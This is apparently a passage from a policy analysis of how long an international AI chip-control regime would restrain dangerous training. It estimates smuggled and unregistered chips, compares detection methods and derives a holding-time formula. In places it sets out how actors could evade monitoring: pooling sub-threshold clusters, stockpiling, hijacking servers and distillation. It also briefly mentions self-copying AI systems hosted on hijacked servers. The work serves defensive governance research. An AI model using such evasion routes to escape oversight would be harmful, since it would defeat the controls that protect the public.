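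Researchers need chips to test new methods, so restricting chips might also slow the search for ways around the restrictions. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked this against 36 past innovations in the pre-training of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original research paper to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

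A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2's training. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10^19 FLOP in total, on one machine with eight much older chips. At the speed assumed for the draft agreement, 16 H100s could repeat them all in about 40 minutes. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they are quicker ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware to test. For example, testing ZeRO, a method of spreading training across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

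Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. He acknowledges that his figures leave out failed experiments, many of the later tests of whether a method still worked at scale, and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI, which may need more compute. On the other hand, people working under a cap would be more economical. They could stop unpromising experiments sooner, run their chips for longer or look for methods that suit small models.

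The compute that researchers use for these innovations has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year in operations and 2.1 times in hardware speed. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 H100s would be a much greater obstacle. But researchers with more chips run larger experiments, so the compute they use may have grown faster than the compute they need.

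Counting innovations gives a small adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a few innovations matter far more than the rest. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that any limit on compute, including a legal one, may slow progress substantially, because people confined to small runs cannot get the gains that appear only in large ones and may not notice that a method has such gains. Before Chinchilla scaling, researchers had settled on the wrong balance between model size and data, partly because they had worked it out on models that were too small. Under a strict cap on compute, they might not have discovered the mistake.

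However, the Transformer, the most valuable innovation on the list, took so little compute to invent that Barnett's cap would easily have allowed it. It already did better than the older design in small experiments. A cap in 2017 would have delayed the proof of how much better it was, but probably not the invention. The effect of a cap today would depend on whether the next important method also shows some advantage at small scale, which nobody can know beforehand.

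If so much of the gain came from two changes, an average annual rate also gives a false impression of steady decline. While chip controls are in force, the compute required could change little for five years and then fall by a factor of 100 because of a single new idea.

Methods that already exist are a more immediate problem. Mertens and colleagues found that, among smaller models, some developers would need 61 times as much compute as others to get the same results. Even within one company, the compute efficiency of different models can vary by more than 40 times. Some of this variation comes from good data or a strong teacher model, which may be hard to pass on. But when an employee moves or a company's methods leak, a weaker developer can catch up without anyone doing new research. A freeze on chips would not stop existing methods from spreading in this way. A cautious assessor would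 therefore assume that the compute needed for a capability keeps falling at its recent rate for the first few years of a regime.

### Restricting the research itself

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett says that governments would probably need some restrictions on research, like those in the draft agreement, to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Inspectors could verify such a ban by keeping track of the relevant researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. A researcher could keep an idea to himself, but inspectors could still establish where he works, who his colleagues are and what hardware they use, and check his answers against what others tell them. They could also notice if several leading researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same closed site. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because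 so few people can advance the field.

Whistleblowers would make cheating riskier. Suppose a secret project employs 50 people and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent. Over three years it is 95 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is only illustrative, and the chance would be lower in a country that punishes leaks severely. A rival government would know this, so an absence of reports from such a country would reassure it less than an absence of reports from a country that protects whistleblowers.

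Barnett himself objects that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state might also refuse inspectors access to its classified programmes, and even an honest state could not then prove that it wasn't doing banned research. In his 2025 study, Barnett accepts that limits on innovation would delay benefits as well as dangers, though he thinks the tradeoff is probably worthwhile.

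It is also hard to say what the ban should cover. FlashAttention, one of the 36 innovations, produces exactly the same results as the method it replaced but in less time. This makes training cheaper, but it also helps any business that runs a model, so banning such work would hurt ordinary users. Permitting it would let training costs keep falling.

If most progress comes from data, a ban on research into algorithms would miss much of it. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, a company that prepares training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Inspectors would have to watch this industry as well as a small community of researchers. They could examine the industry's contracts and payments, so large data projects might be easier to find than a few people with a new idea. But a small team could use existing models to generate its own data.

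### When AI systems do the research

Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective if AI systems can do the research. A secret project might then need five people instead of 50. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project within a year, the probability of at least one report falls from 64 to about 10 per cent. Scher and Thiergart say that finding better training methods is mostly standard research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early. The compute needed for a capability could then fall quickly, and a regime would have to monitor smaller amounts of compute.

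How fast the compute needed for a capability falls depends on whether AI progress speeds up further progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers, which is roughly what a freeze on chip production would impose. In his model, this requires two things. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task fast enough, or the tasks left to people will hold back progress. It also has to do more work per chip fast enough, or the fixed supply of chips will be spread too thin.

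For the second condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency in running models, not training them, by the growth rate of research effort. He estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year in logarithmic units, a ratio of 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient. The acceleration would continue with any figure above 2, so the condition is only just met. The first condition is met by a wider margin, with a ratio of 3.45.

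All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of the event, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency improves. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the combinations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

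The model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold progress back. A strict regime would create that shortage, so 49 per cent is probably too high for a regime that works. Anson Ho leans towards thinking that limited compute would prevent a runaway acceleration, partly because of the evidence that large gains need large runs. He still sees about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold improvement in a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a limited supply of training data would also slow the acceleration but not stop it.

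Automated research would also change what inspectors have to look for. The draft agreement lets declared data centres keep running existing models for customers, and a large data centre could run far more automated AI researchers than any small hidden cluster. Barnett says that once models can do AI research, a regime would have to detect it among the tasks they perform, or ensure that the chips run only approved models that can't do it. Detecting it would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would need some way to see what customers ask the models to do.

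## Counting the chips a regime would not control

Inspectors can see what customers are doing only on chips they know about. To estimate how many chips would escape them, an assessor can start with every AI chip ever sold and subtract those that have worn out and those the regime has registered:

unregistered chips = chips sold − chips worn out − chips registered.

Nobody outside the industry knows the first number exactly, and because the answer is a small difference between two very large numbers, a slight error in the first can make the answer badly wrong. The assessor should therefore also estimate each main group of missing chips separately.

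### The world's stock and its owners

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, which would bring the total to about 52 million by the end of 2026. Quarterly sales lead to a similar total. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments of about 4.5 million in all for the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add 33 million, for a total of 53 million. The two calculations probably use much the same sales data, so their agreement doesn't show that the data are right. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an error margin of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A round 50 million is accurate enough for what follows.

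On these figures, over 60 per cent of the chips in the world at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old. If governments had started counting chips as they left the factory that January, they would have records of most of the stock by the end of the year. Each year of delay adds to the number of unrecorded chips that someone later has to find.

Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out chips from smaller makers and chips not yet sold. It does not subtract chips that have gone out of use, but sales have grown so fast that this makes little difference to the total.

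Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use from such companies. The United States has received 72 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including chips made in China.

Many of the chips are also in buildings that outsiders can find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers locate large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. They estimate that the sites they had mapped by 3 December 2026 hold 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The five largest sites listed by Epoch AI together hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's stock, so inspectors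 could begin monitoring that share by visiting five sites.

A government might be able to trace the unmapped half, because it could demand sales records. Epoch AI works mostly from public sources and gives priority to the largest sites, but some of the sites it leaves out are still very large. Colossus 2, the biggest on its list, has about 1,200 H100-equivalents for each megawatt that its computers draw. A 100-megawatt site with the same chips would hold about 118,000, and Epoch AI warns that many data centres smaller than this could together hold a significant share of the world's capacity.

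### Smuggled chips

The best-studied missing chips are those smuggled into China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a 90 per cent interval of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concludes that smuggling has probably been large enough to significantly undermine the controls. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the estimate through 2025, to a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

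Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It first added up the public allegations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of that. American prosecutors have charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. The older cases are much smaller, and one that ended in a plea deal involved 1,776 chips.

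To get from allegations to a total, the assessor has to guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected.

If 80 per cent of the allegations are accurate and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is about 900,000. It would be 280,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, and 2.3 million if 10 per cent is. Epoch AI considers that whole range of detection rates plausible. It chose a median of 25 per cent partly because tax evasion is detected at that rate, though the comparison is not close. Its median estimate from this method is lower, at 530,000, because it allows for the chance that many of the chips in the two big cases never reached China.

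The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI assumes a typical dealer sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and gets a median of 700,000 chips. The two methods' results are close, but each is uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

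These estimates count chips that the American government has lost track of, but the Chinese government may know much more about them. Selling the chips is legal inside China and dealers advertise them openly, so if China joined a treaty and meant to keep it, its police could probably find a good part of them. American inspectors would find this harder because they would lack complete sales records to check China's declarations against. An assessor should therefore count smuggled chips as missing mainly when estimating what the Chinese state could hide, and as partly recoverable when estimating what a private Chinese company could hide. The estimates cover only chips smuggled into China, so any chips smuggled into other countries would be additional.

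### Small buyers, stockpiles and closed sites

Far more chips have gone to small buyers through legal sales. The five largest owners had about 14 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally acquired or made about 1.2 million, and that Elon Musk's xAI had roughly 660,000. That leaves about 4 million. Some belong to large cloud companies that inspectors could visit in the first week, and the rest to start-ups, universities and ordinary businesses. *AI Chip Owners* lists these buyers under "Other" because Epoch AI cannot identify them individually. The 4 million presumably include most of the smuggled chips too, since smuggled chips are usually first sold legally to someone outside China. Adding the smuggled chips to the world total would count them twice.

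China's own chip production matters more for the future than for the present stock. Huawei shipped about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 3 per cent of the quarter's total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, which comes to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. But outsiders have limited information about China's hardware. Only three of the 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped by September were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds for the same reason.

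Barnett warns that a government expecting a treaty might also put chips aside before it took effect, to keep some unmonitored capacity. The amounts need not be conspicuous. If China held back 5 per cent of Huawei's output from that one quarter, it would have 6,600 H100-equivalents in a warehouse, drawing no power and giving off no heat. Other countries with access to foreign chips could do the same.

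Nobody has published a good estimate of the chips in military data centres. Barnett expects that states may refuse to include these sites in a count. Even an honest state then could not show its rivals that a closed site contains only what it claims. Sales records could give inspectors a rough upper limit on the number of chips the military holds, since even a secret programme probably bought its chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. The records would not show how the military uses them.

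The inventory should list gaming chips separately, because Epoch AI's world total excludes them and a treaty that tried to register them would have to cover chips in millions of homes. For harms that need only one copy of a small model, the assessor should assume that everybody has the hardware. Gaming chips are much less suitable for training a large model, because each has little memory and home internet connections between them are slow.

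### Why a small share can be a large number

Suppose someone wants to perform a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times the level at which the draft agreement of November 2025 would ban a run, and is willing to wait a year. At the speed assumed for the draft, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second. There are 31.5 million seconds in a year, so one chip performs about 3.1×10^22 FLOP, and the run needs

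10^25 ÷ (3.1×10^22) ≈ 320 chips.

It would need 800 with 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of maximum speed. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips, 290,000, is about 900 times the smaller figure. The next table shows how much computing an incomplete register would leave outside the regime, assuming a world stock of 50 million chips.

| Share of the stock missing from the register | H100-equivalents | Compute in one year, if one actor held them all |
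|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 500,000 | 1.6×10^28 FLOP |
| 0.1 per cent | 50,000 | 1.6×10^27 FLOP |
| 0.01 per cent | 5,000 | 1.6×10^26 FLOP |
| 0.001 per cent | 500 | 1.6×10^25 FLOP |

Even a register that covered 99.9 per cent of the world's chips would miss enough of them to repeat the training of Grok 4 three times in a year. Epoch AI estimates that this training took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Barnett also argues, without giving numbers, that a large share of chips can stay easy to track while the rest are enough for a dangerous run.

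The table overstates the danger in one respect, because no single actor would hold all the missing chips. If 500,000 of them are spread across small companies in groups of ten, each group could take decades to reach 10^25 FLOP. The assessor therefore also needs to estimate the largest number of chips that one organisation could gather without being noticed. That number may be a few hundred for a criminal group, but tens of thousands seems possible for a state that has stockpiled chips or that shelters the buyers of smuggled ones. This estimate matters more than the global total, and there is much less evidence for it.

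Subtraction alone will not expose a cheat, because an error of 1 per cent in the figure for chips sold is 500,000 chips, more than almost any secret project would use. Inspectors would need records of individual chips, with serial numbers, to trace a particular shipment.

### How governments would look for them

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from a known starting point instead of searching for secret data centres, which could be in any large building. The draft agreement's plan for locating chips takes the same approach and adds other methods to find those missing from the sales records.

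Inspectors would start with the largest clusters, because these could be used to break the training limits fastest and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to be monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's rule that states have 120 days to bring all of them into declared buildings. The first-day target also assumes that governments have already spent months locating the sites and training staff. Large data centres could stay where they are, with guards and cameras, while those below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into shared facilities. Owners would keep their property and could still use it for permitted work.

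Scher and colleagues rate each method by the size of cluster it can find. The table shows the smallest cluster, in H100-equivalents, for which they consider each method very useful, both to a government searching its own territory and to foreigners checking that government's declaration.

| Method | Own government | Foreign inspectors | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | 1,000 | 16 | Smuggled and resold chips |
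| Physical inspection | 100 | 100 | Places that nobody suspects |
| Satellites and aircraft | 10,000 | 10,000 | Small sites and stored chips |
| Electricity data | Only a supplement | 10,000 | Sites that use no more power than an ordinary business |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 | Only a supplement | Small, loyal teams |
| Payment for handing chips in | 16 | Only a supplement | Owners who want to keep them |
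| Watching the black market | 16 | 16 | Chips that never change hands again |
| Whistleblowers | Only a supplement | 16 | Projects in countries that punish leaks severely |

Investigators would rely mainly on sales records, collecting several years of them from chip designers, server makers and distributors and comparing them with what owners had declared. A designer's records often don't identify the final user, because the designer may deliver its chips to a company that assembles servers. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the chips passed through a company that looked like a real customer. Even an accurate record of the first buyer would have led investigators to the wrong company.

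Satellite images are good for finding the biggest sites. AI data centres need cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which are usually visible from above, and Epoch AI's researchers have found unknown sites while looking for others nearby. But some Amazon buildings have no fans visible outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's chips. Satellite images also give only a rough idea of how many chips a site holds. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If a state declared 100,000 chips at a site and installed 130,000, a satellite image might still be consistent with the declaration. The extra 30,000 would be enough for a very large training run, and only a count inside the building would find them.

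Finding chips by their electricity use has a similar limit. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips draws as much power as a small city, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter and desalination plant to check that none has become a data centre. But an H100 uses 700 watts, or roughly 1,400 with the building around it, so the 320 chips in the example above would draw about 450 kilowatts, as plenty of ordinary commercial buildings do. The newest chips do the same work with less power, so this method will become less effective.

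For clusters of that size, governments would have to rely on people. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, and officials could offer owners money or cheap electricity to move their hardware into a monitored building. Scher and colleagues also propose that governments buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere. They suggest software updates that make a chip report its location, but an owner can decline the update, and a breach-resistant regime could not rely on the report anyway.

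Foreign governments cannot run undercover operations so freely on another state's territory. They would depend on defectors, their own spies and *challenge inspections*, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. If one secret cluster were hidden among 1,000 plausible buildings, 18 random inspections would have less than a 2 per cent chance of finding it. The right to inspect is valuable when other evidence has narrowed the list to a handful of sites and the host cannot exempt a building by calling it military.

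### Clusters below the limit

All these methods are weakest for groups of chips near the limit of 16 H100s. Rahman finds that a developer who pooled many clusters below the limit could exceed the training thresholds in existing and proposed rules, though this would cost more than training in a single data centre. He bases this finding on a simulation that extrapolates well beyond the largest published experiments, but he considers the general conclusion robust.

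Rahman does not think governments could solve this by slowing or watching internet traffic, and he recommends three main remedies. One is a registry that records who owns each chip, who they transfer it to and when it goes out of use. A good registry would be especially effective against pooled clusters, which work less efficiently than a data centre and so need more chips. New chips could also prove their location electronically. Most existing chips cannot, and he expects this gap to last as long as they remain in use.

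The second is a limit on memory. If a regime counts only computing speed, an owner can stay below the limit by using older chips that are slow but have enough memory for a large model. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. He estimates that this would force a violator to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would make a 10^25 FLOP run about 50 per cent more expensive. A well-funded state could pay that. The larger benefit is that more sites require more purchases, buildings and staff.

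Those staff are the reason for his third remedy, a programme that rewards whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays people who report fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman rates whistleblowing as highly effective against companies and other private groups but not against states, because a programme run by one country cannot easily reach or protect people inside another country's secret project. He rates a registry and a memory limit as moderately effective against states.

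### Chips that wear out

If a regime controls all new production, the number of chips outside it can only fall. The best public evidence on how fast it would fall comes from Meta, which recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Rahman calculates that this is one failure per 50,000 hours of chip use. A chip that runs all year is used for about 8,800 hours, so 320 chips would have about 56 failures a year.

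If every failure destroyed a chip, an unregistered stock would shrink by about 16 per cent a year and halve in four years. The real decline would be slower, because technicians can fix some failures by replacing cables or other parts, and businesses in China already repair AI chips. An owner could also take parts from dead servers or store some chips for later use. Epoch AI notes that the lifetime of AI hardware is disputed, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

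Ageing therefore helps the regime, but it is not enough on its own. Even on the pessimistic assumption, a violator loses half his chips in four years, while better training methods could reduce the number he needs by much more. Ageing is more useful against someone who has only just enough chips. If he has 320 and loses 50 in the first year, he has to find replacements, and each black-market purchase gives the police another chance to catch him.

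### Computing power that someone else owns

A register of owners cannot show that an outsider has taken over a server. The chips are still in the right building, the serial numbers still match, and the owner may not know that someone else is using part of the machine's time. The criminals who ran up large bills on other people's AI accounts in 2026 were already using computing power this way. Hijacked servers could also host the self-copying AI systems that Barnett considers.

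Short thefts can add up. If attackers controlled 0.1 per cent of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents for a single day, they would get as much computing as 137 chips provide in a year. But the computing would be scattered, and a long training run needs many machines to work together for months. Suppose an attacker needs 20 hijacked clusters of 16 chips, and each owner has a 5 per cent chance per month of noticing the slower service or the higher electricity bill. The chance that all 20 go unnoticed for even three months is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The attacker could replace lost clusters, but every discovery would give investigators a machine to examine.

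Hijacking is therefore a greater danger for running models than for training them. An eight-chip server can run a capable open-weight model, and an attacker who needs it for only one night may finish before the owner checks the bill. If attackers can break into any computer, an assessor should assume that criminals can sometimes use a few such servers, whatever the register contains.

Physical measures would limit how much they could use. The draft agreement would require monitored data centres to have devices that restrict how much data can go in and out. An electricity meter that is not connected to any network would show inspectors if supposedly idle chips were working. Neither measure would protect the small clusters that the regime does not cover. Their owners could disconnect them from the internet when they are not in use, but no treaty proposal yet requires this.

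## Calculating how long a regime would hold

A regime's *holding time* is how long it keeps a given capability from a given kind of actor. An assessor can calculate it from estimates of how many chips escape the regime and how fast the compute needed for training falls.

### The formula

Suppose that a capability takes C operations to train today, that an actor's unmonitored chips can perform S operations in a year, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the actor needs C ÷ g^t operations. A one-year training run comes within reach when this has fallen to S, or when g^t = C ÷ S. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

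years = log(C ÷ S) ÷ log g.

The draft agreement of November 2025 would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 2,500 times as much. If the compute needed to match Grok 4's abilities falls to a third each year, the holding time for those abilities is log 2,500 ÷ log 3, or 7.1 years.

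The table repeats the calculation for larger clusters and other rates. A rate of 3 is close to the older estimates, 10 is the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and 60 is the faster of MIRI's two measurements. A rate of 1.5 is below all the main estimates and covers the case where the regime slows research.

| Unmonitored H100s | Shortfall (C ÷ S) | Years at 1.5 | Years at 3 | Years at 10 | Years at 60 |
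|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,500 | 19.3 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 14.8 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 9.1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The middle rows correspond to more permissive proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two. *A Narrow Path* would require licences only for clusters faster than 10^17 operations per second, about the speed of 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* only for clusters faster than 10^18, about the speed of 1,000 H100s.

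The bottom row represents a state with a secret stock. At a rate of 3, its 10,000 chips reduce the holding time from seven years to 15 months. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out carefully concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. An actor with 100,000 could repeat Grok 4's training in less than five months with today's methods, so the regime's holding time against that actor is zero.

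Each doubling of the unmonitored chips shortens the holding time by as long as the required compute takes to halve, which is 7.6 months at a rate of 3 and 3.6 months at a rate of 10. An assessor who underestimates a hidden stock tenfold therefore overstates the holding time by about two years at a rate of 3. Choosing the wrong rate can cause a larger error, since moving from 3 to 10 shortens the holding time in the top row by almost four years.

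A regime would hold for less time against an actor who can keep buying chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3 a year. For an actor limited only by a budget, multiplying the annual factor of 3 by 1.3 gives 3.9, which shortens the 7.1 years to 5.7. This does not apply if the regime keeps new chips out of private hands.

The formula gives the date when a one-year run could start, not the date when the model is finished. A violator can also start earlier and accept a longer run, or wait for better methods and finish faster. If he uses the methods available when he starts, the finishing date is

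t + C ÷ (S × g^t),

and it is earliest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln g years. That is 11 months at a rate of 3 and five months at a rate of 10. The 16 H100s would then produce the model after 8.1 and 4.2 years, and the 10,000 hidden chips after 2.3 and 1.4 years. The extra months hardly change the result for the small cluster, but they more than double the time for the hidden stock at a rate of 10.

### When somebody already has a copy

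All these figures apply only if the actor has to train the model. If the actor can download or steal a model with the capability, and has enough chips to run it, the holding time is zero, however strictly the regime controls training.

For a closed model, the holding time ends when the weights leak or when training becomes cheap enough, whichever comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a leak is 20 per cent a year. The chance that the weights stay secret for the 7.1 years in the table is then 0.8^7.1, or about 21 per cent, and a leak becomes more likely than not after just over three years. Lowering the limit on chips from 16 to eight adds less than eight months to the holding time at a rate of 3. Unless the chance of a leak is very low, improving the developer's security would add more.

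A rival who can query the model without having a copy of it can still save compute through distillation. Training DistilBERT took about 3 per cent of the compute used to train its teacher. A saving that large would reduce the shortfall from 2,500 to 75. At a rate of 3, the holding time would fall to 3.9 years.

An actor could also retrain an older model to add new capabilities. If retraining a copied model took 10^24 FLOP, instead of the 5×10^26 needed to train one from nothing, a cluster of 16 H100s would be short by a factor of only five. At a rate of 3, the holding time would be about 18 months.

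The result therefore depends mainly on whether anyone trained the dangerous model before the regime began. The same rules that could hold for seven years would hold for no time at all if they took effect a month after a developer published the model. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that governments have to halt development before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards they would also have to control inference, which is much more intrusive. Nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, so a regime that starts late cannot restore the situation that existed before training.

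A zero in this calculation means that the actor can use the capability, though not necessarily on a large scale. If a harm requires thousands of copies running at once, the assessor should instead calculate how long the actor will take to get enough chips.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the actor has the best methods, suitable data and a skilled team. A criminal group may have none of these. Much of the measured fall in the compute needed for training may come from better data, so the compute needed by a group that cannot get such data would fall more slowly. If the group's methods and data are two years behind the best, the regime would hold against it for two years longer.

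A violator also risks discovery. If a secret cluster has a 5 per cent chance of being found each month, a one-year run has a 54 per cent chance of finishing (0.95^12), and a two-year run has a 29 per cent chance. The risk of discovery protects a regime best against actors with few chips, who have to run them for longer, but small clusters are also the hardest to find.

Other omissions make the regime look stronger than it is. The formula assumes that the compute needed falls steadily, but real progress sometimes comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A future hundredfold jump would remove 4.2 years from any holding time at a rate of 3. It might also come without warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to see that the limits were failing.

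Longer reasoning can also replace some training. If it made up for a hundredfold cut in training compute, the holding time for 16 H100s would fall from 7.1 years to 2.9 years, though each answer would take more computing.

The rate may depend on how much compute people can use. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* builds on the finding that a few methods, above all the Transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. If one counts the growth in training runs, efficiency improved by a factor of about 21,400 between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. If runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it would have improved by a factor of only 155, doubling about every 13 months. The slower doubling corresponds to a rate of about 1.9 and a holding time of 12 years for 16 H100s.

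Forethought concludes that a firm cap on the size of training runs would need less help from research restrictions than Scher and colleagues suppose. That seems too strong for Scher and colleagues' draft, because a year's work on 16 H100s is 200,000 times larger than 10^18 FLOP, so the cluster would benefit from much more of the gain. For runs of 10^23 FLOP, about half of that year's work, Epoch AI quotes a rate of 2.23 from Gundlach and colleagues. At that rate, the regime would hold for about 9.8 years. Forethought also warns that if each scale of computing has its own discoveries, future progress could be faster or slower than in the past.

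Finally, the formula covers only secret cheating by people under the regime. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A member country could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. With a million H100-equivalents, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. They say that if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

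### A forecast of progress with slower growth in compute

Chip restrictions may also delay capabilities that nobody has yet. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the delay if developers' computing power grew more slowly. They measured progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. The research organisation METR found that time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially over that period.

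In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Efficiency in turn improves faster when developers use more compute for experiments. Since compute and time horizon have both grown steadily, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth).

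If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. All these dates depend on the seven-month doubling, so a faster trend would bring them forward.

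They checked part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which uses the same training methods across model sizes. Time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted, but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. The same framework implies that the compute needed for a given time horizon falls 3.5-fold a year, but the 95 per cent interval, about 2 to 37, is too wide to help much in choosing a rate for the holding-time formula.

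The central assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit the discovery of better methods. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only slightly, with a halving of compute growth slowing the time horizon's growth by 45 per cent instead of 50. But the model rules out a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems do the research without needing more chips. It is also hard to reconcile with Barnett's finding that half of 36 past innovations would have been possible on eight H100s.

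The forecast is for slower growth, whereas a strict treaty would stop growth altogether. Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency would then keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year, so a regime would hold for longer than the formula gives with a constant rate. An assessor could treat this as the favourable case and a constant rate of 10 as an unfavourable one.

### Lowering the limits over time

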